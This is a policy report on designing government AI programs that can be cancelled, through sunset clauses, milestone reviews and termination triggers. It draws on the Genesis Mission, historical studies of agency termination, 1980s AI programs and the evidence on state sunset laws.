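# Designing national AI programs that can be cancelled: sunset clauses, milestone reviews and termination triggers

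## What is a national AI program, and what would make one cancellable?

A national AI program is a large artificial-intelligence effort that a government directs and funds, whether its own staff or contractors do the work. It is cancellable if a lawful decision can stop it at a cost and within a time that decision-makers would accept. These limits are the most important part of the definition because a legislature can end almost anything it has started. In practice, a program is not cancellable if closing it costs more than finishing it, or if it takes three years to wind down when the reason for closing it is urgent.

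A government might want to cancel a national AI program because it has failed, or because private companies have built the same thing sooner and the program no longer has a purpose. The government might also conclude that the systems under development have become too dangerous to continue. This last reason sets AI apart from a delayed dam or an unwanted fighter jet, since the harm may grow while officials debate whether to stop.

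Lawmakers have four main devices for keeping a program cancellable. A sunset clause ends a law, power or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A milestone review is a scheduled decision on whether a program may enter its next phase. A termination trigger is a condition, written in advance, that requires a program to pause or end if it is met. An off-ramp is a plan for pausing, shrinking or closing a program, with money already set aside to carry it out. The cost of using any of these depends on the funding rules and on contractor concentration, or how much the program relies on one or a few suppliers.

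### Proposals for an AGI project

The best-known official proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects security. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved, is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It asked Congress for broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding, so that the executive branch could sign long agreements with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also asked for a "DX" rating, a defense priority that puts a project's orders ahead of other customers' orders. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told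 Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch.

Both measures would speed up the program. Multiyear contracting would probably also make it more expensive to stop, because the government would commit to several years of work at once. The recommendation includes no end date or review.

Earlier in 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast something similar in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and presented this mainly as a prediction. He thought it could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without literal nationalization. It might be a joint venture of cloud providers, AI laboratories and the government, with trillions of dollars from Congress and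 a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site. He argues for government control mainly because he believes startups cannot protect their models from foreign spies and no chief executive should hold that kind of power alone.

Matt Chessen, a RAND fellow and former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, accepted the ambition of a Manhattan Project for AI but proposed the Apollo program as a better model in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). By their figures, the two programs each cost roughly 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, or $100 billion today. But the Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at a single use, while Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses. They argued that a secret AGI effort would make the public lose trust in AI and could start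 a militarized race with China that the United States might lose. Their alternative covers education, help for small businesses, safety research, data infrastructure and new power plants.

The choice between these models affects how a program could end, although neither side makes its case on those grounds. A single chain of command could halt a secret project quickly, but few outsiders would know enough to demand that. Many more people could judge an Apollo-style program, but no single decision would end it because it would consist of dozens of efforts with separate budgets and beneficiaries.

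### The Genesis Mission

The United States has started something narrower. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its focus is AI for science. The Department of Energy is to build a platform that joins its supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the mission's stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

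The order committed no money. Two weeks later the department announced $320 million in awards, but Zhang noted that these seemed to mix new work with programs already under way, some of which had opened for applications in 2024. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that by November 2026 about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and industry another $2.5 billion, much of it as computing time and access to models. The $5 billion comes out of the budgets of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). Skinner reported that the Department of War alone expected to contribute over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027.

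Most of the first-year results are counts of activity. In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects involving 342 institutions, the largest a three-year, $60 million effort on nuclear energy (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). By October the total had reached 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The mission has also unveiled its platform, and its consortium of outside partners has grown to around 70 organizations. None of these results yet measures scientific productivity. Gil has named four metrics: computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the problem-solving ability of the models, and whether scientists adopt them. In Zhang's account, he set no target for any of them, so it is hard to say what result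 would count as failure.

The executive order has no end date, no independent review and no condition that would require the mission to pause or stop. It sets deadlines at 60, 90, 120, 240 and 270 days, the last for an attempt to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one scientific problem, but it sets no consequence if the department misses one. The Secretary of Energy must update the list of scientific challenges every year and send the President an annual report on the platform's status, its users, research outcomes, partnerships and any further authority or support the mission needs. The department therefore assesses the mission it runs and reports to the office that launched it. The report does not have to cover the risks of the models or whether the mission should continue.

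A president can revoke an executive order at will, and this is currently the simplest way to end Genesis as a single program. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GENESIS Act* (2025), a bill introduced in December 2025, has one operative sentence, which would give the Genesis order the force of law notwithstanding any other law or executive order. A later president presumably could not then revoke the order alone, and the bill includes no sunset clause or review to replace that power.

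One piece of the funding does expire. In July 2025 Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million for scientific data and "self-improving" AI models, available only through September 30, 2026, according to *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation. That date is the department's deadline for committing the money, but it does not end the work. The full section, which CustomsMobile reprints, contains no review or stopping condition.

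By contrast, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union and participating states buy and run supercomputers, has an end date of December 31, 2033, set by its founding law, Council Regulation 2021/1173. In 2024 the Council expanded the undertaking's tasks to include "AI factories", centers that give companies and researchers computing power to develop models. An end date means that someone must make a case for extending a program, though it evidently does not keep the program from growing before then.

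### From authorization to contract

In the US, a program normally has two laws behind it, an authorization that permits it and a separate appropriation, usually annual, that funds it. The agency then commits the money by signing a contract or awarding a grant, a step budget officials call obligation, and pays as the work proceeds. The program can be stopped at any stage, but stopping generally costs more at each later one.

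Congress can refuse an authorization, repeal it or let it lapse. Genesis as a whole never had one, because the President launched it under powers the executive branch already had. Congress's first real chance to reject the program therefore came with the budget. In April 2026 the White House requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to oversee the mission. It planned to take the money from unspent funds in the 2021 infrastructure law, but the House Appropriations Committee left the transfer out of its bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). By November both chambers had rejected the request, Wilkinson reported, and a Senate draft instead capped Genesis-related work in three Energy Department offices at about $467.8 million. A stopgap law kept the department funded at fiscal 2026 levels until December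 11.

The refusal did not stop the mission. Most of its money is in other agencies' accounts. To end it through the budget, Congress would have to find the relevant lines in each account or forbid spending on Genesis by name. The stopgap law also shows that when Congress cannot agree, last year's spending tends to continue.

Congress can take back appropriated money that an agency has not yet obligated. It did so in 2025, when it rescinded all the unobligated balances of the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 climate and energy law. The Congressional Research Service also describes a White House request to cancel $15.2 billion in unobligated infrastructure-law money. Agencies can also stop just before they obligate money. The Department of Energy attached a notice to its July selections stating that selection "is not a commitment by DOE to issue an award" and that it may rescind a selection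 for any reason during negotiations.

Once the agency has signed, it can still decline to fund a further phase. The 12 "Phase II" awards of October 2026, worth $159 million, went to teams that had already shown some results. Funding projects in phases lets officials drop one before the next phase begins, which is a modest form of milestone review, done inside the department and for single projects. The government can also end a contract midway, but it will then owe the contractor money, known as termination liability.

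### What a cancellation can undo

Spending is the easiest thing to reverse because uncommitted money stays in the Treasury, although the government can't recover most of what it has already paid out. Organizational changes are harder to reverse. A department can close an office, end contracts and reassign staff within months, but reassembling a dispersed research team takes much longer, so a pause that lasts too long becomes a cancellation even if no one intended it.

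Capability may be impossible to reverse. It consists partly of what people have learned, which they take with them to their next job, and partly of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model and can be copied like any file. Aschenbrenner fears espionage because a spy who steals the weights of a superintelligent system has the system itself. Chessen and Martell call the worldwide spread of AI advances since 2017 "rapid and irreversible", and think attempts to lock up the knowledge will probably fail.

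Genesis is designed to share its results. Congress required that models built with the $150 million be made available to the scientific community through a shared cloud service, and the executive order calls for standard model-sharing agreements with outside partners. The Department of Energy also launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative in August 2026, according to the announcements on its *The Genesis Mission* (2025) page. Closing the mission would end new training runs and free the supercomputers for other work, but a university that had already downloaded a model would still have it.

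How much this matters depends on why a government is stopping the program. Halting the spending achieves nearly everything if the program is wasteful, but it may achieve little against a dangerous one unless the decision comes before the training run, or at least before the weights leave the facility.

### Arguments for and against cancellability

One reason to build in a way to stop a national AI program is uncertainty. Nobody can say in advance which large AI effort will work or what a system will be able to do, so a government that cannot stop has to be right at the start. Aschenbrenner, who wants a national project to go ahead, imagines its leaders facing ambiguous safety measurements and wondering whether to delay the next training run by three months. They can only choose to delay if somebody has the authority to order it. Another reason is public trust. Chessen and Martell argue that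 people accept a technology when they understand its risks and know how to limit them. A credible power to stop is one such limit, though Chessen and Martell do not draw that conclusion.

Long-term commitment also has value. Gil calls Genesis "a decade-long endeavor", and told Wilkinson that it cannot reach the intended scale unless Congress adopts it as its own. Universities hire and companies build because they expect a program to last, and some will stay away or charge more if it might be cancelled at the next review. Advocates of speed add that any interruption would help a rival.

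Another objection is that whoever holds power can misuse the ability to cancel programs easily. In July 2026, government lawyers stated that officials had ended nearly 300 renewable-energy grants "solely" on the basis of whether recipients had supported President Trump in the 2024 election (Thomas, 2026, *Energy Department pulled grant money from states that didn't vote for Trump*). Defenders of cancellability can answer that officials cancelled these grants at their own discretion, which would be narrowed by a written condition and an independent certifier (the person or body that formally decides whether the condition has been met). This answer has some force, but it assumes that the certifier stays independent under pressure. It also leaves open whether governments need special cancellation provisions at all, which depends on how often they close programs that are no longer useful when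 no law requires them to decide whether to continue.

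## Do government programs usually outlive the reasons for them?

American political scientists long assumed that a government agency, once created, would last more or less forever. Herbert Kaufman was the first to count how many survived. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) listed 175 agencies that existed inside the US executive departments in 1923 and found that 148 still existed in 1973. Only 27, or about 15 percent, had disappeared. Also in 1976, Colorado passed the first state sunset law, on the similar assumption that agencies would not close unless a law required a decision on whether to keep them.

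Later counts are very different. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, using the *United States Government Manual*, which lists abolished agencies in an appendix. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 had ended, or 59 percent. The article misprints the share as 62 percent, but Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives 59 percent in its summary of the study.

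### Why the counts differ

Part of the gap comes from the choice of agencies. Kaufman compared the agencies that existed at two dates fifty years apart, so he missed the many that were founded and abolished in between. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, traced the 63 federal bodies created in Franklin Roosevelt's first term and found that just over half lasted no more than 12 years. Only 16 still existed in 2007. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the departments, which may be easier to abolish, and he admitted that his selection leaned "heavily in favor of continuity."

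The 15 percent figure is a fairer measure than the one Lewis uses. Lewis restates Kaufman's result as 27 deaths among 421 agencies, which makes government look even more durable, but that total includes 246 agencies founded after 1923 that Kaufman counted only because they were alive in 1973.

The studies also disagree about what counts as an agency's death. For Kaufman, an agency survived as long as it kept an unbroken boundary around itself, even if its work changed. Lewis counts a death when an agency disappears with all its functions, or when its name, location and functions all change together, even if the staff stay on. His count therefore includes both the Bureau of Mines, which lost its personnel and most of its work in 1995, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, whose remaining duties went to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017),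 in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, compare a dozen studies and show how much the definition can change the result. In two counts of British agencies, each covering 23 years, the shares that ended were 58 and 71 percent.

It can be unclear when a program has been eliminated. The government set up the Federal Helium Reserve in the 1920s to supply airships. It went on selling helium from the site for decades after 1995, when Boin and colleagues consider Congress to have eliminated the reserve, and sold the facility itself only in 2024.

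A government that wants to stop a dangerous AI program needs a strict definition of cancellation, because closing an office doesn't remove the danger if the same researchers continue the same work in another department. This kind of continuation seems to be common. Libgober (2020), in *Agency Failure and Individual Accountability*, used 200 million federal employment records from 1974 to 2016 to follow the staff of agencies that Congress abolished after they were widely seen as failures. Most had about the same jobs and pay prospects as they would have had otherwise. NASA's Constellation program, which President Obama moved to cancel in 2010, also partly survived under another name.

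These numbers are also hard to apply to AI because Lewis left research and educational bodies, including NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, out of his sample. Those are the bodies most like a national AI program.

Studies of programs are somewhat more relevant than studies of agencies, since an agency can drop a program without closing. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed every federal domestic program established between 1971 and 2003. They counted programs that ended separately from those that were merged or restructured, and found that both outcomes were common. A program was more likely to end or lose funding when the parties' strength in Congress was very different from when the program was enacted.

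### When programs end

Lewis found that politics also affects whether agencies survive. An agency that had survived so far was about 67 percent more likely to end in a given year under a president from a different party than the founding president. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. On this evidence, the Genesis Mission is relatively exposed to termination while it rests on an executive order, and the GENESIS Act would put it in the group less likely to end.

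An agency's risk of termination also depends on its age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, analyzed 395 of these agencies and found that the risk is low in the first year, peaks at around year five and then declines. Their explanation is that politicians create an agency without knowing whether it will work and learn mainly from occasional, visible failures. Because closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, they wait until they have seen enough evidence. If AI programs follow the same pattern, politicians will be most willing to close one in its early years, perhaps before anyone knows what its models can do.

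The agencies that died were not necessarily the ones no longer needed, but the New Deal offers some of the better evidence that purpose matters. Eight of the bodies in Boin and colleagues' study existed to provide relief during the Depression, and they lasted about 8 years on average, compared with 31 for the rest. Democrats also closed most of the New Deal bodies that died, so a change of party can't be the whole explanation. The relief agencies had an unusually clear reason to end, though, because the emergency had visibly ended. It will be much harder to agree that a program to speed up science, or to stay ahead of China, has achieved its goal.

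### Who defends a program

The usual explanation for why programs persist is that their benefits go to a few people while everyone shares the costs. A company with a $100 million contract will hire lobbyists to keep it, but the contract costs each American taxpayer less than a dollar, which is too little for anyone to organize over. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) makes the general argument that small groups with large stakes organize more easily than large groups with small ones. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that most voters are too busy to follow federal policy and that legislators tend to act on failures only after a scandal.

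The same imbalance can end a useful program. Congress created the Renegotiation Board in 1951 to recover excess profits from defense contractors, and required it to seek reauthorization often. By Libgober's account it returned about $1 billion to taxpayers at a cost of about $100 million, although by the early 1970s it was badly run and had a huge backlog. It then began to improve under Goodwin Chase, a more aggressive member whom President Carter made chairman. Contractors lobbied against it, its authorization lapsed in 1976, and Congress stopped funding it in March 1979. Opponents argued that the board was obsolete because thousands of auditors now checked contracts in advance. Some of them probably believed this, but the board had also started to cost the industry money, which gave them another reason to say it. A rule that ends an AI program when it is no longer needed would invite the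 same kind of argument from the program's rivals and contractors.

Closing an agency also costs money at first. Carpenter and Lewis list severance pay, relocation and the favors needed to win votes. They find that agencies are less likely to be closed when the federal deficit is high. One would expect the opposite if closures were mainly a way to save money. In 1996 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary told Congress that abolishing her department would save little because most of its programs would continue elsewhere. She cited an estimate that an earlier abolition plan would save only $3.5 million, from eliminating the secretary's own office.

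### Escalation of commitment

Officials may also keep a program going because they chose it. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting more into a failing course of action to justify having started it. In the classic experiment, Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played a company executive who gives $10 million in research money to one of two divisions. Half the students chose the division themselves, and the rest were told that someone else had chosen it. All of them then learned how that division had performed and split another $20 million between the two. Students who had picked a division themselves and then saw it do badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other groups gave the previously chosen division between $8 million and $10 million.

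Later attempts to replicate this have had mixed success. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one failure in 2021 and one mixed result in 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support. Personal responsibility therefore looks like a less reliable cause of escalation than the original study's fame suggests. Even without it, the lobbying and closing costs described above would keep many programs running.

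Limits set in advance seem to help. Simonson and Staw reported in *Deescalation Strategies* (1992) that people committed less to a losing option if they had first set a minimum target and agreed to change course if the option missed it. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested managers deciding whether to abandon a failing product. Managers were more willing to quit if they had committed to a stopping rule beforehand or were new to the decision. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan studied a working organization and found conditional support for separating the person who starts a project from the person who later decides on it. Genesis currently lacks this kind of separation, since the Energy Department both runs the mission and reports on it.

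Preset limits can also stop good projects. In experiments published in 1995, Chip Heath found that people who had set a budget sometimes quit when they reached it, even though spending more would have paid off. This is a risk for AI research, where a project may overspend for a year and then produce something valuable. The experiments show that a limit can change how an individual student decides in a laboratory, but not that it will bind a government, where contractors, employees and members of Congress may ask for exceptions.

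### The Manhattan Project after the German threat faded

The Manhattan Project is probably the best-known program to continue after its original reason had gone. Refugee physicists had pressed for an American bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an Allied intelligence team that followed the armies into Europe, reached Strasbourg and found the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's scientific head, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted more proof, and he had it by April 1945, when Alsos found a small experimental reactor at Haigerloch that had never sustained a chain reaction.

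Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left the project in December 1944. He explained in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) that he had joined only to deter Hitler, and no longer had a reason to be there once he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. When he asked colleagues why they stayed, they most often said they were scientifically curious about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the Pacific or worried about their careers. Robert Wilson, who led one of the physics groups, called a meeting at Los Alamos on what the bomb would mean for the world. The work continued, and Wilson later regretted not stopping to reconsider when Germany surrendered.

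The government had already found another use for the bomb. In September 1944, two months before Alsos reached Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park that it might be used against Japan "after mature consideration." Secretary of War Henry Stimson wrote in 1947 that he had never heard any responsible official suggest that the United States should not use it in the war. The news from Strasbourg therefore removed only one of their reasons for the project.

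The bomb project came closest to a formal review in March 1945, when James Byrnes, who directed war mobilization, suggested to Roosevelt that a few scientists who had no part in it should review it. He warned that spending was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of success, and that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. Stimson thought the memo was jittery. He showed the president a list of the eminent scientists already working on the bomb, including four Nobel laureates, and no outside review followed. The review Byrnes proposed would have covered only whether the bomb would work, not whether the country still needed it.

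Secrecy was probably the main obstacle to a wider review. Few people knew both what Alsos had found and what was happening at Los Alamos, and the findings went to Groves, who ran the project they called into question. No law or order set a date for reconsidering whether to continue. A review in December 1944 might well have concluded that the project should go on, since the war with Japan was far from over. But somebody would have had to make that case explicitly, and Rotblat would have had a way to object other than resigning.

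### Three AI programs that ended

Japan, Britain and the United States all started large AI or advanced-computing programs in the early 1980s, and all three ended. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason. Britain responded with the Alvey Programme, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative. Both cited the Japanese project when they asked for money.

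| Program | Planned term | Budget | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | 10 years from 1982 | About ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million), over 11 years | Real World Computing, another ten-year program |
| Alvey | 5 years from 1983 | £350 million, of which £200 million was public | A smaller national research scheme and Europe's ESPRIT program |
| Strategic Computing | About 10 years from 1983 | $600 million planned for the first five years; about $1 billion spent by 1993 | Federal high-performance computing programs |

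The Fifth Generation project ran in three stages, and the ministry assessed the work after each one. These assessments changed the goals but didn't threaten the project's survival. Early plans included machines that would translate languages and understand speech, but the work narrowed to parallel computers for logic programming, a way of writing software as facts and rules. The project built these computers, but by then ordinary workstations were so fast and cheap that hardly anyone wanted a specialized machine. In 1992 the ministry offered the software to anyone for free. It extended the project by a year, then paid for two more years to adapt the software to standard computers. So Japan closed the project roughly on schedule, and its successor moved toward other approaches, including neural networks.

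Alvey paid for joint research by companies and universities on chips, software, "knowledge-based systems" and the ways people use computers. A committee under Sir Austin Bide proposed a follow-on program in 1986 with more emphasis on applications. The Thatcher government, which was increasingly reluctant to subsidize research that companies could fund themselves, chose a much smaller scheme. Researchers from the universities of Sussex and Manchester evaluated Alvey as it ran. They found it had met many of its technical aims and taught firms to collaborate, but had not made the British industry more competitive. Their final report came out in 1991, too late to affect the choice of a successor.

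Strategic Computing was the least orderly. Its 1983 plan set dates for three military demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders. *Strategic Computing* (2002), the standard history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, describes a program whose direction changed with its managers. In 1987 Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office and cut AI funding sharply, because he doubted that the approach would lead to real intelligence. The vehicle project ended soon afterward. The remaining work shifted toward faster computers, and the program gradually became part of a new federal effort in that field without anyone formally cancelling it.

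The Japanese and British programs ended when their set terms ran out, so nobody had to win a vote to cancel them. Supporters had to win money for something new, and disappointment affected what they got, most clearly in Britain. The American program ended mainly because of disappointment and a change of manager. No scheduled review stopped any of the three early, so they provide little evidence about whether a government would halt an AI program that was going well but had become dangerous.

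These programs were also easier to end than one would be today. In the late 1980s the market for specialized AI products was collapsing, and few investors or generals thought that stopping would give a rival a decisive advantage. The Fifth Generation project was also easier to close because its central institute had borrowed most of its researchers from companies such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, and they had jobs to return to when the work ended.

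## Do sunset clauses end programs?

A sunset clause puts into law the kind of fixed term that ended Japan's Fifth Generation project and Britain's Alvey Programme. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes a specific clause, which gives one law or program an expiry date, from a general sunset law, which schedules reviews of many agencies and closes each one unless the legislature votes to keep it. Most of the evidence concerns general laws in American states. The agencies reviewed are often small licensing boards, which are very different from a national AI program, but general laws have a longer record than any other sunset device.

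### How an expiry date changes the bargaining

Opponents of a permanent program have to get a repeal through both chambers and past a possible veto to end it. If the law expires, supporters have to do the same with a renewal to keep it. Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that this matters because blocking a bill is almost certainly easier than passing one.

Suppose a program costs $8 billion a year. The executive wants to spend $9 billion and the legislature $4 billion, and each prefers whichever amount is closer to its own figure. The legislature writes the bills but lacks the votes to override a veto by the executive.

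Under a permanent law, the program stays at $8 billion because the executive will veto any cut. Under an expiring law, a veto would leave the program with nothing, so the legislature can offer $4 billion and the executive will sign. The sunset clause halves the program but doesn't end it. The program would end only if the legislature preferred no program to any version the executive would accept.

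The outcome also depends on who writes the renewal bill. If the executive wrote it and the legislature could only accept or reject it, the executive could ask for just under $8 billion. The legislature would accept because that is slightly closer to $4 billion than zero is, and the sunset would have changed almost nothing.

Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, use a more general model of this kind to explain why states keep sunset laws that close few agencies. A legislature can in theory refuse to fund an agency in any year, but the agency is usually part of a larger department, and few people believe a threat to the whole department's budget. A sunset lets legislators threaten one agency at a time. In an admittedly unscientific sample of 15 reviews, they found seven renewals with significant changes and only two abolitions, roughly as the model predicts.

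An expiry date may also help a program get started. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, studied bills in the Congress of 2007–2008 and estimated that adding a sunset raised the chance of passage by 60 percent on average. They isolated the causal effect using differences in how many children legislators had, which works only if family size affects a bill's chances solely through the use of sunsets. In an experiment on public opinion, Underhill and Ayres (2022) found that sunsets did not raise overall support for laws. If the effect on Congress is real, it probably comes from bargaining among legislators, who can compromise more easily on a temporary measure.

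A program passed with a sunset clause as a compromise may not stay temporary. *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* reports experiments in which people were more willing to extend a policy that restricted rights if it had already been in force. The people voting on an expiring program may also treat its existence as normal, even though it legally needs new approval to continue.

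### What happened in the states

Sunset laws spread quickly after Colorado passed the first in 1976. Daniels (1994), in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, counts 36 states that had adopted one by 1981, and 12 that had repealed or suspended theirs by about 1990. Delaware and Nevada were among those 12, but Baugus and Bose found both carrying out reviews again in the 2010s. They counted five states that had repealed their laws and three that had never had one.

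The states had ended 271 boards and agencies by 1982 and about 325 by January 1989. Most of the closures came in the first six years, when states were reviewing bodies that nobody had examined for a long time. Florida ended 90 agencies under its sunset law and created 104 new ones.

A modest share of sunset reviews end in termination. McNeely, in *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* (1994), cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count showing that about 13 percent of the agencies reviewed between 1976 and 1989 were terminated. Baugus and Bose gathered 505 more recent reviews from 11 states, mostly from 2005 to 2014, and found that 104 boards or laws, or 21 percent, had ended. But Ohio, which reviews unusually many small boards and ad hoc committees, accounts for 79 of the 104, and without it the share falls to about 11 percent. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware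 ended nothing in the years covered.

The state figures alone don't show that sunset laws caused the closures, because as many agencies might have closed anyway. If 13 percent of agencies ended at each review, and reviews came every eight years, about 57 percent would be gone after 48 years. Lewis found that 59 percent of federal agencies ended over a similar period, without a general sunset law. This comparison is only rough, because state boards and federal agencies are very different and many of Lewis's agencies were young when the count stopped.

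The bodies that ended were mostly minor. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi complained in 1982 that sunset laws had abolished only trivial regulations, which legislatures would probably have repealed anyway. Some closures also changed little. Maryland ended its State Board of Electrologists, which licensed people who remove hair with an electric current, but gave the work to a new committee under the Board of Nursing. In a more serious case, the Texas legislature let the state's dental licensing board lapse after it and another board failed to reach a compromise that legislators would accept.

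### The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission

The best-known review body is the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, created in 1977, which consists of state legislators and two members of the public and has a professional staff. An agency normally comes up for review every 12 years. It first writes a self-evaluation, and the staff then separately analyze its performance, its costs and whether the state still needs it. The commission holds public hearings and recommends that the legislature keep, change or abolish the agency. If no renewal bill becomes law, the agency has one year to wind up its affairs.

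The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews since 1977. As a result, the state abolished 42 agencies and programs outright (7 percent of reviews) and abolished another 54 but transferred or merged their work. The legislature has been much more willing to change agencies and programs than to end them, and since 2001 it has enacted 80 percent of the commission's recommendations.

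The Texas Lottery Commission shows how an agency can end while its program continues. Reviewers found that the commission was often passive and had no clear vision for its future. In 2025 the legislature declined to pass its renewal bill, so the agency ended. A separate law moved the lottery to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation and ordered another, narrower review for 2028–29. Ending only the agency suits a badly run lottery, but it would leave a dangerous AI program running.

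The commission says it has saved $1.1 billion, or $17 for every dollar the state has given it since 1985, but these figures are largely its own projections. It expects its latest round of 13 reviews to save a net $135 million over five years. Its staff expect faster placement of prisoners in rehabilitation programs to save $147 million, so the round's other changes would together cost about $12 million.

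Reviews also attract lobbyists. In 1993 the Texas insurance regulator came up for review while Governor Ann Richards was trying to reform it, and lobbyists used the review to try to undo some of her changes. She called the process "the lobbyists' full-employment act." That year several of the state's most powerful politicians supported abolishing the commission, but it survived.

### Do sunset laws save money or raise incomes?

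Even when a sunset clause doesn't close a program, an agency that expects a review may run itself better. Studies of state budgets and incomes could in principle detect this.

In his dissertation, *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, Waller (2009) used spending and employment data to compare states with and without sunset laws and to compare four types of sunset law. He concluded that states with sunset laws spend less while providing more services. He attributed this to legislative oversight rather than the closing of obsolete agencies, and found the strongest effect where the law covers all statutory agencies. However, the result depends on his statistical adjustments. Baugus and Bose quote a simpler comparison from the dissertation, in which sunset states spent slightly less, but the difference could be due to chance.

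*An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026), the data release for their 2025 article of the same name, makes a much larger claim. It estimates that sunset provisions raised output per person in American states by $14,000, or 59.8 percent. The study covers 1963 to 2021 and uses difference-in-differences, comparing how incomes changed in states that adopted sunset laws at different times with how they changed in states that had not. This method assumes that similar states would otherwise have grown alike. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt gives a smaller figure of about 27 percent, or $9,000, within ten years of adoption, with the gains tapering off after about five.

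Even the smaller figure is hard to believe. Real output per person in the states grew by about 3.1 percent every two years between 1965 and 2012, or about 17 percent in a decade, according to data published with *More Laws, More Growth?* (Ash, Morelli and Vannoni, 2025). A further 27 percent would bring the decade's growth to nearly 50 percent. The savings Texas reports over four decades come to about $35 per current resident, so almost all of a $9,000 gain would have to come from other sources.

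The proposed mechanism is also too small to explain the claimed growth. The Cicero Institute's *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* (2024), which favors sunset laws, cites an estimate that freezing all federal regulation at its 1980 level would have made the economy 25 percent larger by 2012. It is implausible that closing a few hundred mostly minor state boards produced a larger gain in a third of the time. Ash and colleagues also found that states grew faster when their laws became more detailed, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that removing rules produces growth.

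Oil may explain part of the result. Alaska adopted its sunset law in 1977, the year oil began flowing through the trans-Alaska pipeline. Texas, Oklahoma and New Mexico adopted theirs the same year, shortly before the oil price more than doubled. Prices fell in the 1980s, which could be why the gains seem to fade after five years. Also, 36 states adopted sunset laws within six years, which left few states to compare them with.

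Quandt acknowledges some of these problems. The effect becomes "meaningfully smaller" when he leaves out poorly matched states, and some groups of adopters show losses. The Cicero Institute's *New Research*, which announces the study, gives a range of 27 to 60 percent and mentions neither point. Quandt is chief economist at the institute, which campaigns for the laws the study favors, and Jones works for Vulcan Technologies. Confirmation by researchers with no ties to the institute would therefore be especially useful.

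Quandt and Jones report a more modest finding for Tennessee, which in 1991 adopted a law under which an agency's new rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. They compared Tennessee with a weighted average of other states that resembled it before the law and found a gain of about $3,000 per person. The result covers only one state, and the same method gave inconclusive results for New Hampshire and Utah.

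### Temporary laws and sunsets that depend on results

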